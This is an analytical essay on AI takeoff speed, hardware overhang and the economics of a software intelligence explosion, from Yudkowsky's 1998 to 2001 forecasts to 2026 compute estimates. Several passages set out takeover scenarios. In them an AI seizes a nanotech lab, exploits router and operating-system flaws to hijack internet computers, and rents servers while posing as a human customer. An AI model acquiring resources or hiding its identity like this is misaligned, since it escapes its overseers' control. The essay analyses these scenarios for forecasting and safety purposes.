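| Early 2000 | A superintelligence with a small laboratory | Full nanotechnology in a couple of days, or between a couple of hours and a couple of weeks |
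| May 2001 | An AI that can solve protein folding | Nanotechnology in three or four days |
| August 2001 | A human-equivalent AI | Superintelligence and nanotechnology after a couple of weeks |

These periods exclude the time needed to build the AI. In the 1998 message to Hanson, Yudkowsky thought he could build it within five years with a brain's worth of computing power and the help of a "Manhattan Project". With a substantial fraction of the existing internet instead, it might take ten years. He concluded that humanity already had the resources for a Singularity and had passed "the point of no return in 1996".

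The five-hour forecast is the climax of the story about Planetary Computing Day. At 10 a.m. the AI takes over a nanotechnology laboratory in the Singularity Institute's basement and makes an assembler, a molecular machine that can build others. By 11 a.m. assemblers are quietly multiplying throughout the atmosphere. Yudkowsky introduced this as his "hoped-for timeline", so it is better evidence of what he considered possible than of what he expected. The AI also has all the world's donated computers before its breakthrough, so it doesn't need to find any.

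He was less certain in *The Plan to Singularity*. Based on the 1998 argument, he hoped there was very little chance of ending up with a merely human-equivalent AI. If he was wrong, the institute would have to "grit [its] teeth", tell the public and hope for the best.

### No slow Singularity

By May 2001, Yudkowsky was denying that a slow takeoff was possible. In a 25 May reply to Jones about "poorly defended" computers, he wrote that the only likely outcomes were a hard takeoff or no significant effect on society, and that "[e]ither way you don't get a Slow Singularity."

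Three days later, Yudkowsky described the slow path he was rejecting, in which people build a human-equivalent AI and it "basically hangs around in the same place for the next fifty years". He thought this was silly, like something from *Star Wars*. Samantha Atkins, another Extropian, answered that a slower change might be much better for humanity and that the idea deserved more than a dismissal. Yudkowsky replied that he had been discussing what was possible, not what was desirable. He added that even if every friendly AI agreed to go slowly, somebody would eventually create an unfriendly one that refused.

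His argument also depends on a premise he had stated on 27 May. He believed that an AI would need more ability to transform society gradually than it would need to take off. If so, any AI good enough to cause a slow Singularity would already have caused a fast one. But he gave no reason to believe this premise. A program might do a lot of useful work in offices and factories without being any good at redesigning minds.

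The series also allows for slow takeoffs. An AI with a k of 0.9 never runs away, but it multiplies every improvement its programmers make by ten, which could change society considerably. If k is slightly above 1, the runaway may take decades when each round requires new chips or long experiments.

In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), Yudkowsky compared steady improvement, y = mt, with improvement that feeds back on itself, dy/dt = my, where y is ability, t is time and m is a constant. In the second case, ability grows exponentially. He thought real self-improvement would "either peter out rapidly" or explode. A soft takeoff would require exactly the right law of diminishing returns, which he considered unlikely. One reader objected that m can have any value and that no particular value separates slow from fast.

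Yudkowsky replied to similar objections that the speeds people find comfortable are a small part of the possible range. An AI could be so slow that it seemed stuck, or so fast that nobody could react, and there was no reason for it to land in between. How small that part is depends on the range one considers. If a takeoff could last anything from an hour to a million years, with each tenfold span equally likely, it would have about a 17% chance of lasting between one and fifty years, so the comfortable speeds would be a fairly large part of the range. Another reader noted that people would do all the early work on the AI and keep building parts for it, which ties its early progress to the human timescale. This is a good reason to put the chance higher than 17%.

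### What the internet was worth

On the timetable Yudkowsky gave Finney, doing without the internet would delay a takeoff by a month or two if the AI had the fastest supercomputer, and by two to four months if it had only its programmers' hardware.

These delays are surprisingly short given how much the hardware differs. Half a billion PCs, each performing 10⁹ operations per second, would together perform 5 × 10¹⁷, about 100,000 times as many as ASCI White, the fastest supercomputer at the time. If better software had to close the whole gap in a month or two, its efficiency would have to double every two to four days. Even if slow connections wasted 99.9% of the internet's computing power, efficiency would have to double every five to nine days. These improvements would have to come before the takeoff, while people are still doing much of the programming.

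An AI with a k just below 1 would help them a good deal, so such progress is not quite impossible. Alternatively, hardware might have little influence on when an AI can take off. Then the months could be as few as Yudkowsky said, but a hundred thousand times as much computing power would bring only a small advantage. He did believe that software was the main constraint, but that belief is hard to reconcile with the idea that absorbing the internet would give an AI an enormous boost, unless the boost comes mainly after the AI has learned to use hardware well.

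### What the speed depends on

A takeoff within weeks requires spare hardware that the AI can use almost immediately and a long run of large software improvements. The forecasts that end in a Singularity also require nanotechnology within days.

The world probably had some spare hardware in 2001. Its PCs combined could perform as many operations as 5,000 brains on Moravec's 1998 estimate of the brain's computing power, or 50 on Bradbury's. But an AI as wasteful as the one in *Singularity Analysis* would need the computing power of a hundred brains just to start, which on Bradbury's estimate is twice what all the world's PCs could supply. Whether there was an overhang in 2001 therefore depends on how much computing the brain does and how well the AI's programmers write code, both of which were unknown.

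Taking over the computers would not have delayed the AI much, as the Code Red worm showed. Using them would have been harder, because the AI would have had to redesign much of its own mind to think effectively over slow connections, and a couple of weeks is not long for that. The AI would not have this problem if it started with more hardware than it needed, as the wasteful AI does, or if its owners rented a supercomputer.

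The argument depends mostly on the software improvements, which have the least evidence behind them. In September 1998, Hanson listed three lessons from earlier kinds of growth: people try the easiest big improvements first, most growth comes from many small improvements, and whole economies improve together instead of one creature improving itself. When he asked what Yudkowsky's forecast rested on, Yudkowsky answered, "I designed the thing and this is how I think it will work". Yudkowsky argued that the history of AI consisted of a few breakthroughs separated by long bottlenecks, and that feedback would make the breakthroughs sharper. But Eurisko, which he counted as one of those breakthroughs, needed Lenat's help every morning, and the collapse of AM's discoveries after the first 200 fits Hanson's first lesson well.

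The evidence from computer chess is mixed. Princeton CITP, a technology-policy centre, published a chart in which chess programs' ratings rise in nearly a straight line for more than thirty years, although both the hardware and the algorithms improved exponentially. This suggests that each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the resources by the same factor. However, the result depends on the scale. A lead of 100 rating points means winning 64% of the time, or odds of about 1.8 to 1, and every further 100 points multiplies the odds by 1.8 again. The same programs therefore improved exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. There is no agreed scale for general intelligence, so it is unclear which of these patterns applies to an AI.

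Yudkowsky himself described the pessimistic case in 2013. If an AI puts an amount of work w into improving itself and gains only log(w), reinvesting the gain hardly helps. With w at 1,000, the gain is 6.908 (using natural logarithms). Adding that to w raises the gain only to 6.915, and further rounds barely change it. He thought human evolution was evidence against such steep diminishing returns, because human brains are only about four times as large as chimpanzees' but can do far more.

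He also gave the best reply to this, which is that much of the human advantage may come from language. Language lets huge numbers of people build on one another's discoveries, and a species can start doing that only once. Yudkowsky doubted that all such important thresholds had already been crossed. His doubt is reasonable, but it does not show that k would stay above 1 for long. The question is still relevant even though the singularitarians' designs are not. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* examines whether the returns to software research are greater or less than one.

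Nanotechnology was the premise Yudkowsky knew least about. In 1998 he wrote that he had only a good amateur's grasp of it and relied on Eric Drexler, the field's best-known advocate, for the claim that molecular machines could build things very quickly. In his 2000 plan, he proposed equipping the basement laboratory with a microscope that can move single atoms, a DNA sequencer and a machine for making proteins. After listing this equipment, he warned that he "could be totally off base".

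His May 2001 forecast of three or four days assumed that the AI would design proteins that assemble into molecular machines, order them from commercial laboratories and receive them by FedEx. Solving protein folding was supposed to be the hard part. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes of most proteins accurately, but molecular assemblers did not follow within days or years. Predicting a protein's shape is much easier than designing a set of proteins that can build a factory. The schedule also allows for only one order. If the tenth design were the first to work, the deliveries alone would take thirty to forty days.

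*Creating Friendly AI* defines a hard takeoff as ending at superintelligence, so one could happen without nanotechnology. But nanotechnology was how the AI was supposed to escape the limit on its computing power. Without it, the AI could improve its software and take over every computer it could reach. After that, it would have to wait for factories to make more chips.

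## What is a hardware overhang, and when is there one?

The more spare hardware there is when an AI arrives, the further the AI can get before it has to wait for new chips. Yudkowsky had worked this out by 1998, but the term "hardware overhang" seems to date from 2008. People have since used it to mean at least four different things, so two people can agree that there is an overhang and still expect very different takeoffs.

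### From the open internet to the cloud

In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated on a blog whether an AI could improve itself fast enough to overtake the rest of the world. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) collected the posts in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. On 1 December, Yudkowsky listed factors that might contribute to a hard takeoff, including "hardware overhang in the form of the poorly defended Internet and fast serial computers". The term therefore began partly as a new name for the computers that Leitl and Peterson had called poorly defended.

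The next day Yudkowsky gave an example. An AI on a thousand processors is improving itself, but so slowly that the changes it plans will take fifty years. It looks for flaws in the code of routers and operating systems, and takes over badly protected computers on the internet. Yudkowsky supposed that 10,000 times as much computing power might make the AI improve itself only ten times as fast, which would still cut the fifty years to five. He did not think this would work for a program with no real intelligence to speed up, and he would not fear Cyc, Lenat's later attempt to write down human common sense for computers, even on a computer the size of the Moon.

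Yudkowsky added that the future might offer "more legal ways" to get computing power quickly. An AI could find a product that people wanted in unlimited amounts, rent a huge number of computers, and use half of them to pay the bills.

Carl Shulman, a guest contributor to the debate, had already described an overhang that required no break-ins. He was discussing brain emulations, programs that would reproduce the workings of a scanned human brain, and he asked what would happen once emulated engineers could improve the emulation software. His model has three quantities:

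- *s* is the stock of knowledge, measured in researcher-years of work on the design.
- *h* is the amount of hardware the project has.
- *e* is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run, which depends on *s*.

The project has *h* × *e* researchers, so knowledge grows at the rate

ds/dt = h · e(s)

If *e* rises in proportion to *s*, knowledge doubles at regular intervals. Ten times as much hardware makes each interval ten times shorter, so a doubling that took two years takes about ten weeks. In Shulman's equation, extra hardware only speeds up progress along the same curve, although he expected a tenfold increase to turn slow progress into an explosion. If returns diminish so steeply that progress would have petered out in ten years, the tenfold increase just makes that happen within one year.

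Shulman thought a government could give the project a large share of the country's server farms, and a private company could sell music, books and games made by its emulations and spend the income on computers. Hanson objected that the company loses rent on any emulation it uses for research, so the research costs it as much as it would cost a rival who hired the same emulation. Shulman answered that rivals could not hire one as long as the company kept its design to itself. Hanson is right once emulations are on the market, but Shulman was describing the period before that.

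Other writers soon took up the idea. In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon called it a "computing overhang". Like Vinge in 1993, they expected hardware to keep improving while programmers struggled with the software. They thought AIs could soon outnumber people once that software was written.

Bostrom (2014) brought the term to a much wider audience in *Superintelligence*. He described a hardware overhang as having enough computing power already in existence to run vast numbers of copies of human-level software at great speed. Bostrom expected the project developing the AI to buy most of its extra hardware, since twice the money buys roughly twice the computers and cloud companies can supply them without a wait for delivery. He estimated that a million dollars could increase the computing power of an AI that runs on a PC by a factor of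 thousands, but would add only 1% to that of an AI that already fills a $100 million supercomputer. He mentioned taking over a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, only in parentheses.

AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) defines an overhang as a situation in which large quantities of hardware can switch to running powerful AI as soon as the software exists. This doesn't require theft, because the owner of a server farm can stop the servers' other work, and anyone else can rent servers. Theft matters only if an AI wants more computers than its owner is willing or able to pay for.

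### Software last or hardware last

Whether there is an overhang depends on whether the software or the hardware arrives last. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examines a common forecast that cheap hardware as powerful as the brain would lead to human-level AI within two decades. *Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg, 2010) summarises that paper's argument.

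Suppose researchers already know how to build an AI and are only waiting for a fast enough computer. They will build it as soon as they can afford to, on the largest machine they can get. The first AI then uses all of that machine, leaving no hardware for a second copy. Any intelligence explosion at first goes only as fast as hardware improves. AI Impacts adds that such an AI would be expensive, so it would stay rare for a while.

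Now suppose that the computers are fast enough but nobody knows how to program them. Hardware keeps improving while the programmers work. If computing power per dollar doubles every eighteen months, the number of copies a project can run on the day it succeeds depends on how long the software took:

| Years from sufficient hardware to working software | Copies the same budget can run |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
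| 6 | 16 |
| 15 | 1,024 |
| 30 | About 1 million |

Sandberg concluded that people who are optimistic about software should expect an early and fairly gradual takeoff, while pessimists should expect a late and sudden one. He thought it was hard to argue coherently for a takeoff that is both late and gradual, though many people who think AI is far off also think it will arrive slowly.

He thought there was decent evidence that software was the obstacle. Since 1970, hardware had improved about a billionfold and the number of people in computer science had grown twentyfold, but AI had improved far less. He thought this was because AI depends on rare insights and on experiments that people have to do one after another. 10,000 people working for one year, he thought, probably could not do what 1,000 people could do in ten.

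A project that waited thirty years for its software could run a million artificial researchers, but if human researchers have trouble working in parallel, artificial ones should too. So the same difficulty that explains why the overhang is so large is also a reason to expect less from it. The project could partly avoid this problem by running fewer copies at higher speed, but only if the program can make good use of more processors per copy or the project can get faster processors. Even very fast researchers would have to wait for slow experiments.

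The argument also treats the amount of hardware an AI needs as fixed, although Yudkowsky had pointed out in 2001 that this amount depends on how much the programmers understand. If researchers are steadily reducing both obstacles, neither has to be the last one overcome.

### Four meanings

The 2023 LessWrong post *Taboo "compute overhang"* says that the term has no agreed definition. Its author asked some friends what "hardware overhang" meant and got different answers, most commonly that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The author thought this definition was useless, because very little hardware would be enough with good enough methods. The post recommends either defining the term with each use or avoiding it.

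Most uses fall under one of four meanings:

| What is spare | Example |
|---|---|
| Hardware that exists before the software does | An AI needs 10¹⁵ operations per second. Its owner can divert 10¹⁸, which is enough for 1,000 copies. |
| Room for better algorithms after the first capable AI | The first AI fills a cluster. Better code does the same work with 1% of the computing power, so the cluster can run 100 copies. |
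| Hardware used for training | Training occupies a cluster for months. Running the finished model takes a millionth of the cluster, so it can run a million copies. |
| Hardware that piles up during a pause | Computing power per dollar doubles every eighteen months. After a five-year pause, the same budget buys ten times as much. |

These can occur separately. An AI that fills every computer on Earth leaves no idle hardware, but its algorithms might still have plenty of room for improvement. One contributor to the 2023 discussion therefore distinguished overhangs that exist before the first human-level AI from those that appear after it. Yudkowsky's wasteful AI of 1998 fits the meaning about better algorithms, as does the feedback loop in Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion*, in which AI designs better AI software.

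LessWrong's reference page on "computing overhang" gives a real example of how much can be gained from better algorithms. Between 1988 and 2003, computers became 43 million times faster at solving a standard production-planning problem. Better hardware contributed a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms a factor of 43,000. A problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 could be solved in one minute in 2003. With the old algorithms on the new hardware, it would have taken a month.

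A 1988 computer could therefore have done the job 43,000 times faster with the methods people found over the next fifteen years. But this is only one problem, and the gain over those fifteen years amounts to a doubling about once a year. A fast takeoff would require AIs to find such improvements much more quickly than people did.

### The argument from copies

The best-known argument about training hardware is in Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes. Karnofsky argues that AIs could be dangerous without being smarter than people, because there could be so many of them. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it for a short time, and the same computers can run many copies of the model once training ends.

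If training takes C operations in total and running one copy takes r operations per second, then the same amount of computing can run a single copy for C/r seconds. Karnofsky based his figures on a report by Ajeya Cotra that estimated the computing needed for AI by comparing it with biological systems. He set C at 10³⁰ and r at 10¹⁴:

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years

The company that trained the model could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year each, which Karnofsky compared to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. If the training run lasted a year, its cluster could run all 300 million at once. A cluster that finished the same training in three months would be four times as fast and could run about 1.3 billion at once.

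The exact number is not reliable. Karnofsky's r is a tenth of Cotra's central estimate, and his C is about ten times the computing her report expected to be available in 2036, the year in his example. If each is off by a factor of ten in the direction that inflates the number, there would still be 3 million copies, which is a large workforce.

Training changes the argument about which obstacle comes last. Sandberg assumed that an AI limited by hardware would fill its computer and leave no room for a second copy. That makes sense for a program that people write by hand, which needs hardware mainly to run. But a project that has to train its AI may wait years for enough hardware to do so, and then have far more than it needs to run one copy. It could run many copies within days, so an early takeoff might be less gradual than Sandberg thought.

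Karnofsky also thought the copies could soon increase their number. They could earn money to rent more computers, or research how to run more copies on the same computers. He thought an AI might even rent servers itself by posing as a customer, since customers don't have to appear in person.

However, 300 million copies of a mind are not equivalent to one mind 300 million times as powerful. Yudkowsky made this point in 2008 by noting that four chimpanzees don't add up to one human. Bostrom likewise thought extra hardware would make it easy to run an AI faster or in more copies, but was less sure it would improve the AI's thinking. Karnofsky was only trying to show that AIs could outnumber and outspend people, which doesn't require better thinking. A takeoff to superintelligence would require it, so the copies would have to achieve it through research.

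### Why would anyone leave hardware idle?

In *Superintelligence 6*, a 2014 LessWrong reading group discussion of Bostrom's chapter on takeoff speeds, one participant found it odd that a project would reach human level on very little hardware and only then discover that it could buy more. If hardware is cheap and useful, the project should have bought it long before. It would probably use every easy source of improvement on the way to human level, and each source can provide its boost only once.

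Another participant suggested that an AI might be unable to use the extra hardware until it passed some threshold, but admitted that the threshold would then need explaining. They added that a human-level AI could earn or steal resources that its makers never had, which would matter more for a few people in a basement than for a large government project. The singularitarians expected to be the people in the basement, so the objection works better against Bostrom than against them. The objection also fits deep learning, whose developers use enormous amounts of hardware for training. But it does not affect Karnofsky's argument, in which the spare hardware exists because the developers used so much.

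The price of computing depends on what software can do with it. Suppose a computer rents for $1 an hour and a new AI running on it can do $50 worth of work in that time. If several companies have the AI, they will bid the rent up toward $50. Bostrom expected this to happen in a competitive market. A given budget would then run only about a fiftieth as many copies as it would have at the old price. If only one project has the AI, it can rent computers for much less. A secret or sudden breakthrough therefore produces a larger usable overhang than one that everybody copies.

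Existing computers may also be poorly suited to running the AI. A billion PCs with 16 gigabytes of memory each could together hold 80 million copies of a 200-gigabyte neural network, but no single PC could hold even one. The network could be split among several PCs, but it would run slowly over home internet connections. Bostrom also thought that chips designed for a particular AI might improve its performance by a factor of ten or a hundred. Adding up the world's processors will therefore exaggerate the overhang, perhaps by a lot.

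### After a pause

The newest of the four meanings comes from the debate about whether to pause AI development. Suppose governments ban all progress in AI for five years while chips keep improving. When the ban ends, developers can immediately train much larger models, and several years of progress might happen at once. Researchers and the public would have less time to adjust to each new level of ability than they would have had without a pause.

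For *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, went through several hundred graphs of technological progress. He was looking for a technology that caught up quickly after an outside event had held it back while an important input, such as engines or steel, kept improving. He found no clear case.

The closest precedent was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War and did not properly resume until 1963. By then, engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft. Once drivers put them in cars, the record rose very fast for two years, but it did not quite return to the old trend and soon stalled again. Progress in optical cables paused and then recovered completely, but the delay was technical, because the next generation of cables needed three changes at once. In the LessWrong discussion of the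 post, a commenter accepted that the American navy between the world wars might be a partial precedent, but pointed out that the size of a navy depends mostly on international politics.

Heninger suggested several reasons why such cases are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. Biologists paused all experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974, for instance, and replaced the ban with strict guidelines a year later. Investors and skilled workers also leave a field during a ban and may be slow to return. And if AI companies buy a large share of the world's advanced chips, a pause would reduce the demand that pays for better ones. If computing power per dollar doubled every three years instead of every eighteen months, it would grow about threefold during a five-year pause instead of tenfold.

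A commenter on AI Impacts' blog replied that most technologies are limited by research on the technology itself, so they gain little when an input improves, but that AI may be limited by computing power, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. This is reasonable, and the land speed record partly supports it, because that record depended on better engines. But jet engines improved because air forces and airlines were paying for them. Better chips would need paying customers too, and there would be plenty if the pause stopped companies from training new models but let them keep selling old ones.

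Heninger concluded that a pause overhang is plausible and would be bad, but that people should not treat it as the default. That seems right for a long pause. Chips improve little during a short pause. If hardware performance doubles every eighteen months, it rises by about 5% in six weeks and 12% in three months. Companies may also buy more chips in that time, but a pause that short cannot create a large overhang unless the stock of chips is already growing extremely fast.

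Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, made a similar argument about nonproliferation, meaning policies to keep powerful AI in few hands. In a 2025 presentation, he argued that these policies make shocks "much more sudden" when they do occur, and he recommended making society more resilient instead. He was not discussing hardware, but like opponents of a pause, he argued that restrictions can replace many small changes with one large one.

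Karnofsky considered the related danger of deliberately keeping human-level AI to a tiny part of the world's computers. The rest would then be what Shulman called "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". Anyone who could rent enough computers could create a large number of AIs, and a single AI that broke into a few servers could start doing the same. Pausing chip production as well would reduce this risk. Sandberg had mentioned slowing Moore's Law as a possible precaution in 2010, but doubted that anyone would want to do it.

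## How much computing power does deep learning need, and would that slow a takeoff?

A limit on chip production would hold back today's AI companies because deep learning, the method behind the leading systems of 2026, needs an enormous amount of computing. A neural network starts with no abilities and has to acquire them all in training. The singularitarians planned to write most of a seed AI's abilities by hand, so the program would have needed a computer mainly to run.

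### What the computing is for

A network's parameters start as random numbers, and pretraining, the first stage of training, adjusts them until the network predicts text well. The network learns rules of grammar and facts of chemistry that nobody programmed in, because they improve its predictions. A single token carries very little information about either, so pretraining takes trillions of tokens.

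Predicting one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out the adjustments takes about four more. With N parameters and D tokens, training therefore takes about

C = 6 × N × D

operations. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3 × 10²³ operations.

Bigger networks can learn more from bigger datasets, so developers tend to increase both together, and doubling both quadruples the computation needed for training. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that about 20 tokens per parameter gave the best result for a fixed amount of training computation. At that ratio, 10²⁶ operations are enough to train a network of roughly 900 billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens. Developers now use far more data for a network of a given size, because a smaller network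 takes less computation to run afterwards. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) puts the increase at up to a hundred times.

Adding computing power to deep learning brings steeply diminishing returns. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2020 that a model's prediction error fell in proportion to the computing used to train it raised to the power of -0.05. At that rate, each 10% cut in error takes about eight times as much computing as before. Companies kept paying for more because small reductions in error came with large gains in what the models could do.

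### The largest training runs

As of mid-2026, the largest training run Epoch AI knew of was still Grok 4's. It used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, some 1,600 times as many as GPT-3's. Larger runs have very probably taken place since, but the leading companies rarely publish the figures. If the fivefold yearly growth has continued, the largest run of December 2026 is about ten times as large as Grok 4's.

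Epoch AI estimates the cost of a training run by dividing its operations by the speed the chips actually achieve, then multiplying the resulting chip-hours by the hourly rent. NVIDIA's H100 chip can perform at most 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. If the chips achieve 40% of that and rent for $2 an hour, Grok 4's training took about 350 million chip-hours and cost $700 million. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would have needed nearly five months. The estimates charted in Poleg's *The price of the frontier* also put the most expensive run in the hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4's in 2023. Poleg's companion chart, *Frontier training power draw*, shows the largest run drawing more than 100 megawatts, about as much as a small city.

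The data centres cost much more than any single training run, since their owners use them for years, both for training and for experiments and paying customers. The one that Anthropic and Amazon built at New Carlisle, Indiana, cost $35 billion and has 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. At 40% of peak speed, it could repeat Grok 4's training in three weeks. By November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee was the largest data centre in the world. In February 2026, Alphabet told investors to expect $175–185 billion of capital spending that year, and Amazon about $200 billion, much of it for AI. In 2001, Hixson had expected $10,000 to buy more than enough hardware for a seed AI.

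Developers can buy more chips, but they can't usefully extend training runs indefinitely. Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, and expects the largest ones to reach that length around 2027. Longer runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so once runs stop getting longer, developers will have to add chips faster or accept slower growth.

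### Fifty million years

The 32 processors that Yudkowsky once gave as an example together perform 6.4 × 10¹⁰ cycles per second, or about 2 × 10¹⁸ a year. If each cycle counts as one operation, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take them 50 million years. The table lists other jobs.

| Job | Operations | Time on 32 processors |
|---|---|---|
| The largest experiments by Patel and Han | 10¹⁹ | 5 years |
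| Training Pluralis-8B | 3 × 10²² | 15,000 years |
| Thirty years of a human brain, at Moravec's 1998 rate | 10²³ | 50,000 years |
| Training GPT-3 | 3 × 10²³ | 160,000 years |
| A run of 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ | 50 million years |
| Training Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 250 million years |

Nobody could have trained a modern AI on a small cluster in 2001, even with today's methods and data. A tenfold error in converting cycles to operations would not change this conclusion.

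The same cluster could have run a trained model, though. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token. Pluralis-8B has 8.6 billion parameters, which take up about 17 of the cluster's 32 gigabytes of memory. The cluster's processors could do the arithmetic for up to four tokens a second. So if someone had sent the trained parameters back to 2001, a small office could have had a slow but fluent chatbot. The singularitarians were right in the narrow sense that modest hardware could run surprisingly capable software, but they lacked the computation needed to produce it.

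The figure of 50 million years also applies only to the way neural networks learn now. A human brain learns a language and a profession in thirty years, or about 10⁹ seconds. On Moravec's estimate, that takes 10²³ operations, 5,000 times fewer than Grok 4's training. On the highest estimate that Bostrom considered, 10¹⁷ operations per second, it takes 10²⁶, only five times fewer. A better learning method might therefore save a great deal of computing or only a little, depending on how much the brain does. But even the lower figure would take the cluster 50,000 years. For 32 processors to be enough, the programmers would have had to supply nearly everything themselves, as Yudkowsky intended, and nobody has yet built a general AI that way. Lenat's Cyc did not become one after decades of work, which is decent evidence that building one is harder than the early plans assumed but doesn't prove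 that no compact design exists.

Yudkowsky still takes that possibility seriously. In a 2021 essay he rejected forecasts, including Cotra's, that use the brain's computing power to predict when AI will arrive. He argued, much as he had twenty years earlier, that the amount of computing power an AI needs depends on what its makers understand. But he came to see large clusters as the immediate danger. In March 2023, in *Time*, he called for governments to shut down all the large clusters and cap the computing power anyone may use for training, then lower the cap over the years as algorithms improved. His 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggested that nobody should be allowed more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international supervision. Eight H100s perform about 8 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at their peak, which is equal to 80 brains on Moravec's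 estimate and 120,000 times the old cluster. A limit that low makes most sense if one expects algorithms to improve greatly.

### Better algorithms on the same chips

How fast a takeoff could go depends on how quickly algorithms can improve when the chips stay the same. Accelerating progress of this kind is called a software-only intelligence explosion, the modern version of Yudkowsky's feedback loop between intelligence and efficiency.

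Economists now describe the loop with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start with algorithmic efficiency, A, which doubles whenever a given ability takes half as much computing to train. Raising A affects the rate of new discoveries in two ways. Past discoveries make the next ones easier or harder to find, and more efficient algorithms produce more capable AIs, which help with the research:

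E = (direct effect of A on discovery) + (effect of A on capability × effect of capability on discovery)

Without any more chips or people, progress speeds up if E is above 1 and slows down if E is below 1. For example, once algorithms become ten times as efficient, their efficiency grows at 158% of its earlier rate if E is 1.2, and at 63% if E is 0.8. Yudkowsky's 2008 equation, dy/dt = my, is the case where E is exactly 1 and the growth rate never changes.

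E can change over time. A feedback loop may be strong for a while and then weaken as some resource runs short, so Cunningham and colleagues allow for temporary spurts of acceleration. They also point out that fully automating AI research isn't enough for an explosion, although Good thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

Their rough calibration uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on engineers' reports, they estimate that each point has added about 9% since coding agents launched. Over ten points, that would make research 2.4 times as productive, compared with 4.0 times at the 15% threshold. By this measure, progress was not sustaining its own acceleration in September 2026, though the gain per point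 had been rising.

### How much have algorithms improved?

Cunningham and colleagues report that the training needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fell by a factor of 700 over the next seven years, or about 2.5 times a year. Another 700-fold gain would cut the 50 million years to about 70,000, a second to a century, and a third to less than two months. But this gain is for matching a small, old model, and methods for training a large one may not improve as much.

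Patel and Han studied where such gains come from. They took the best public training recipe and text collection from different years between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on the combinations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were nearly independent, so together they made training about 44 times as efficient over six years, or 1.9 times as efficient each year.

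These results support both sides. Most of the improvement in data came from filtering, which an automated researcher could probably do by training on different selections and comparing the results. Such experiments also need little computing power at this scale. However, a researcher can't keep filtering a fixed stock of text forever, and large models may benefit less from careful selection because they have room to learn from mediocre text too. The largest models in the experiment used 50 million times less computing power than Grok 4. Patel and Han also think that better designs helped mainly by making larger training runs possible, since networks tend to become unstable or run out of memory as they grow. That benefit would matter much less in an intelligence explosion where nobody has more chips.

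A group led by Hans Gundlach at MIT found strong evidence in 2025 that gains in algorithmic efficiency depend on scale. An earlier estimate was that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. The group tested the main innovations on small models, surveyed the literature for the rest, and could account for a gain of less than 100 times. Experiments at several scales raised that figure to 6,930, mostly from replacing an older type of network with the transformer, whose advantage grows with the amount of computing. With little computing power, much of the improvement that people had attributed to better algorithms does not appear.

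Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, has worked out what this means for an explosion. Many models use a number r, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of the inputs to research. If r is above 1, there is an explosion. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains how growing training runs can inflate r, using invented numbers:

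1. A company trains a model in 2025 with 10²⁵ operations, and a better one in 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵.
2. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ to match the 2026 model, so the company reports that its algorithms became about 3.3 times as efficient.
3. It then tries the 2026 algorithms with only 10²⁵ operations. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match the result, so the gain at constant scale is only 2.5.

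Davidson thinks the correction is small because companies probably compare models only a few months apart, during which their training runs do not grow much. He also wants them to publish the second measurement. But in his own example the correction is large enough to change the outcome. Growth rates depend on logarithms, and ln 2.5 is 23% smaller than ln 3.3, so an r of 1.2 would become 0.9 and the explosion would die out. His numbers are only illustrative, and the real r might be far enough above 1 that the correction doesn't matter, but nobody outside the companies can tell.

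### Can more researchers replace experiments?

New training methods often seem promising but fail when tested, so AI research needs computing power for experiments as well as people to think of them. Automation could supply millions of artificial researchers, but in a software-only explosion they would all have to share the existing chips.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe the problem with a standard formula from economics. Research effort, F, depends on research computing, K, and labour, L:

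F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight on computing, and σ measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for a shortage of computing, but if σ is below 1, F approaches a ceiling however much labour there is. The table keeps computing fixed and gives the two inputs equal weight.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | A million times | Ceiling |
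|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 14 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 1,000 | None |
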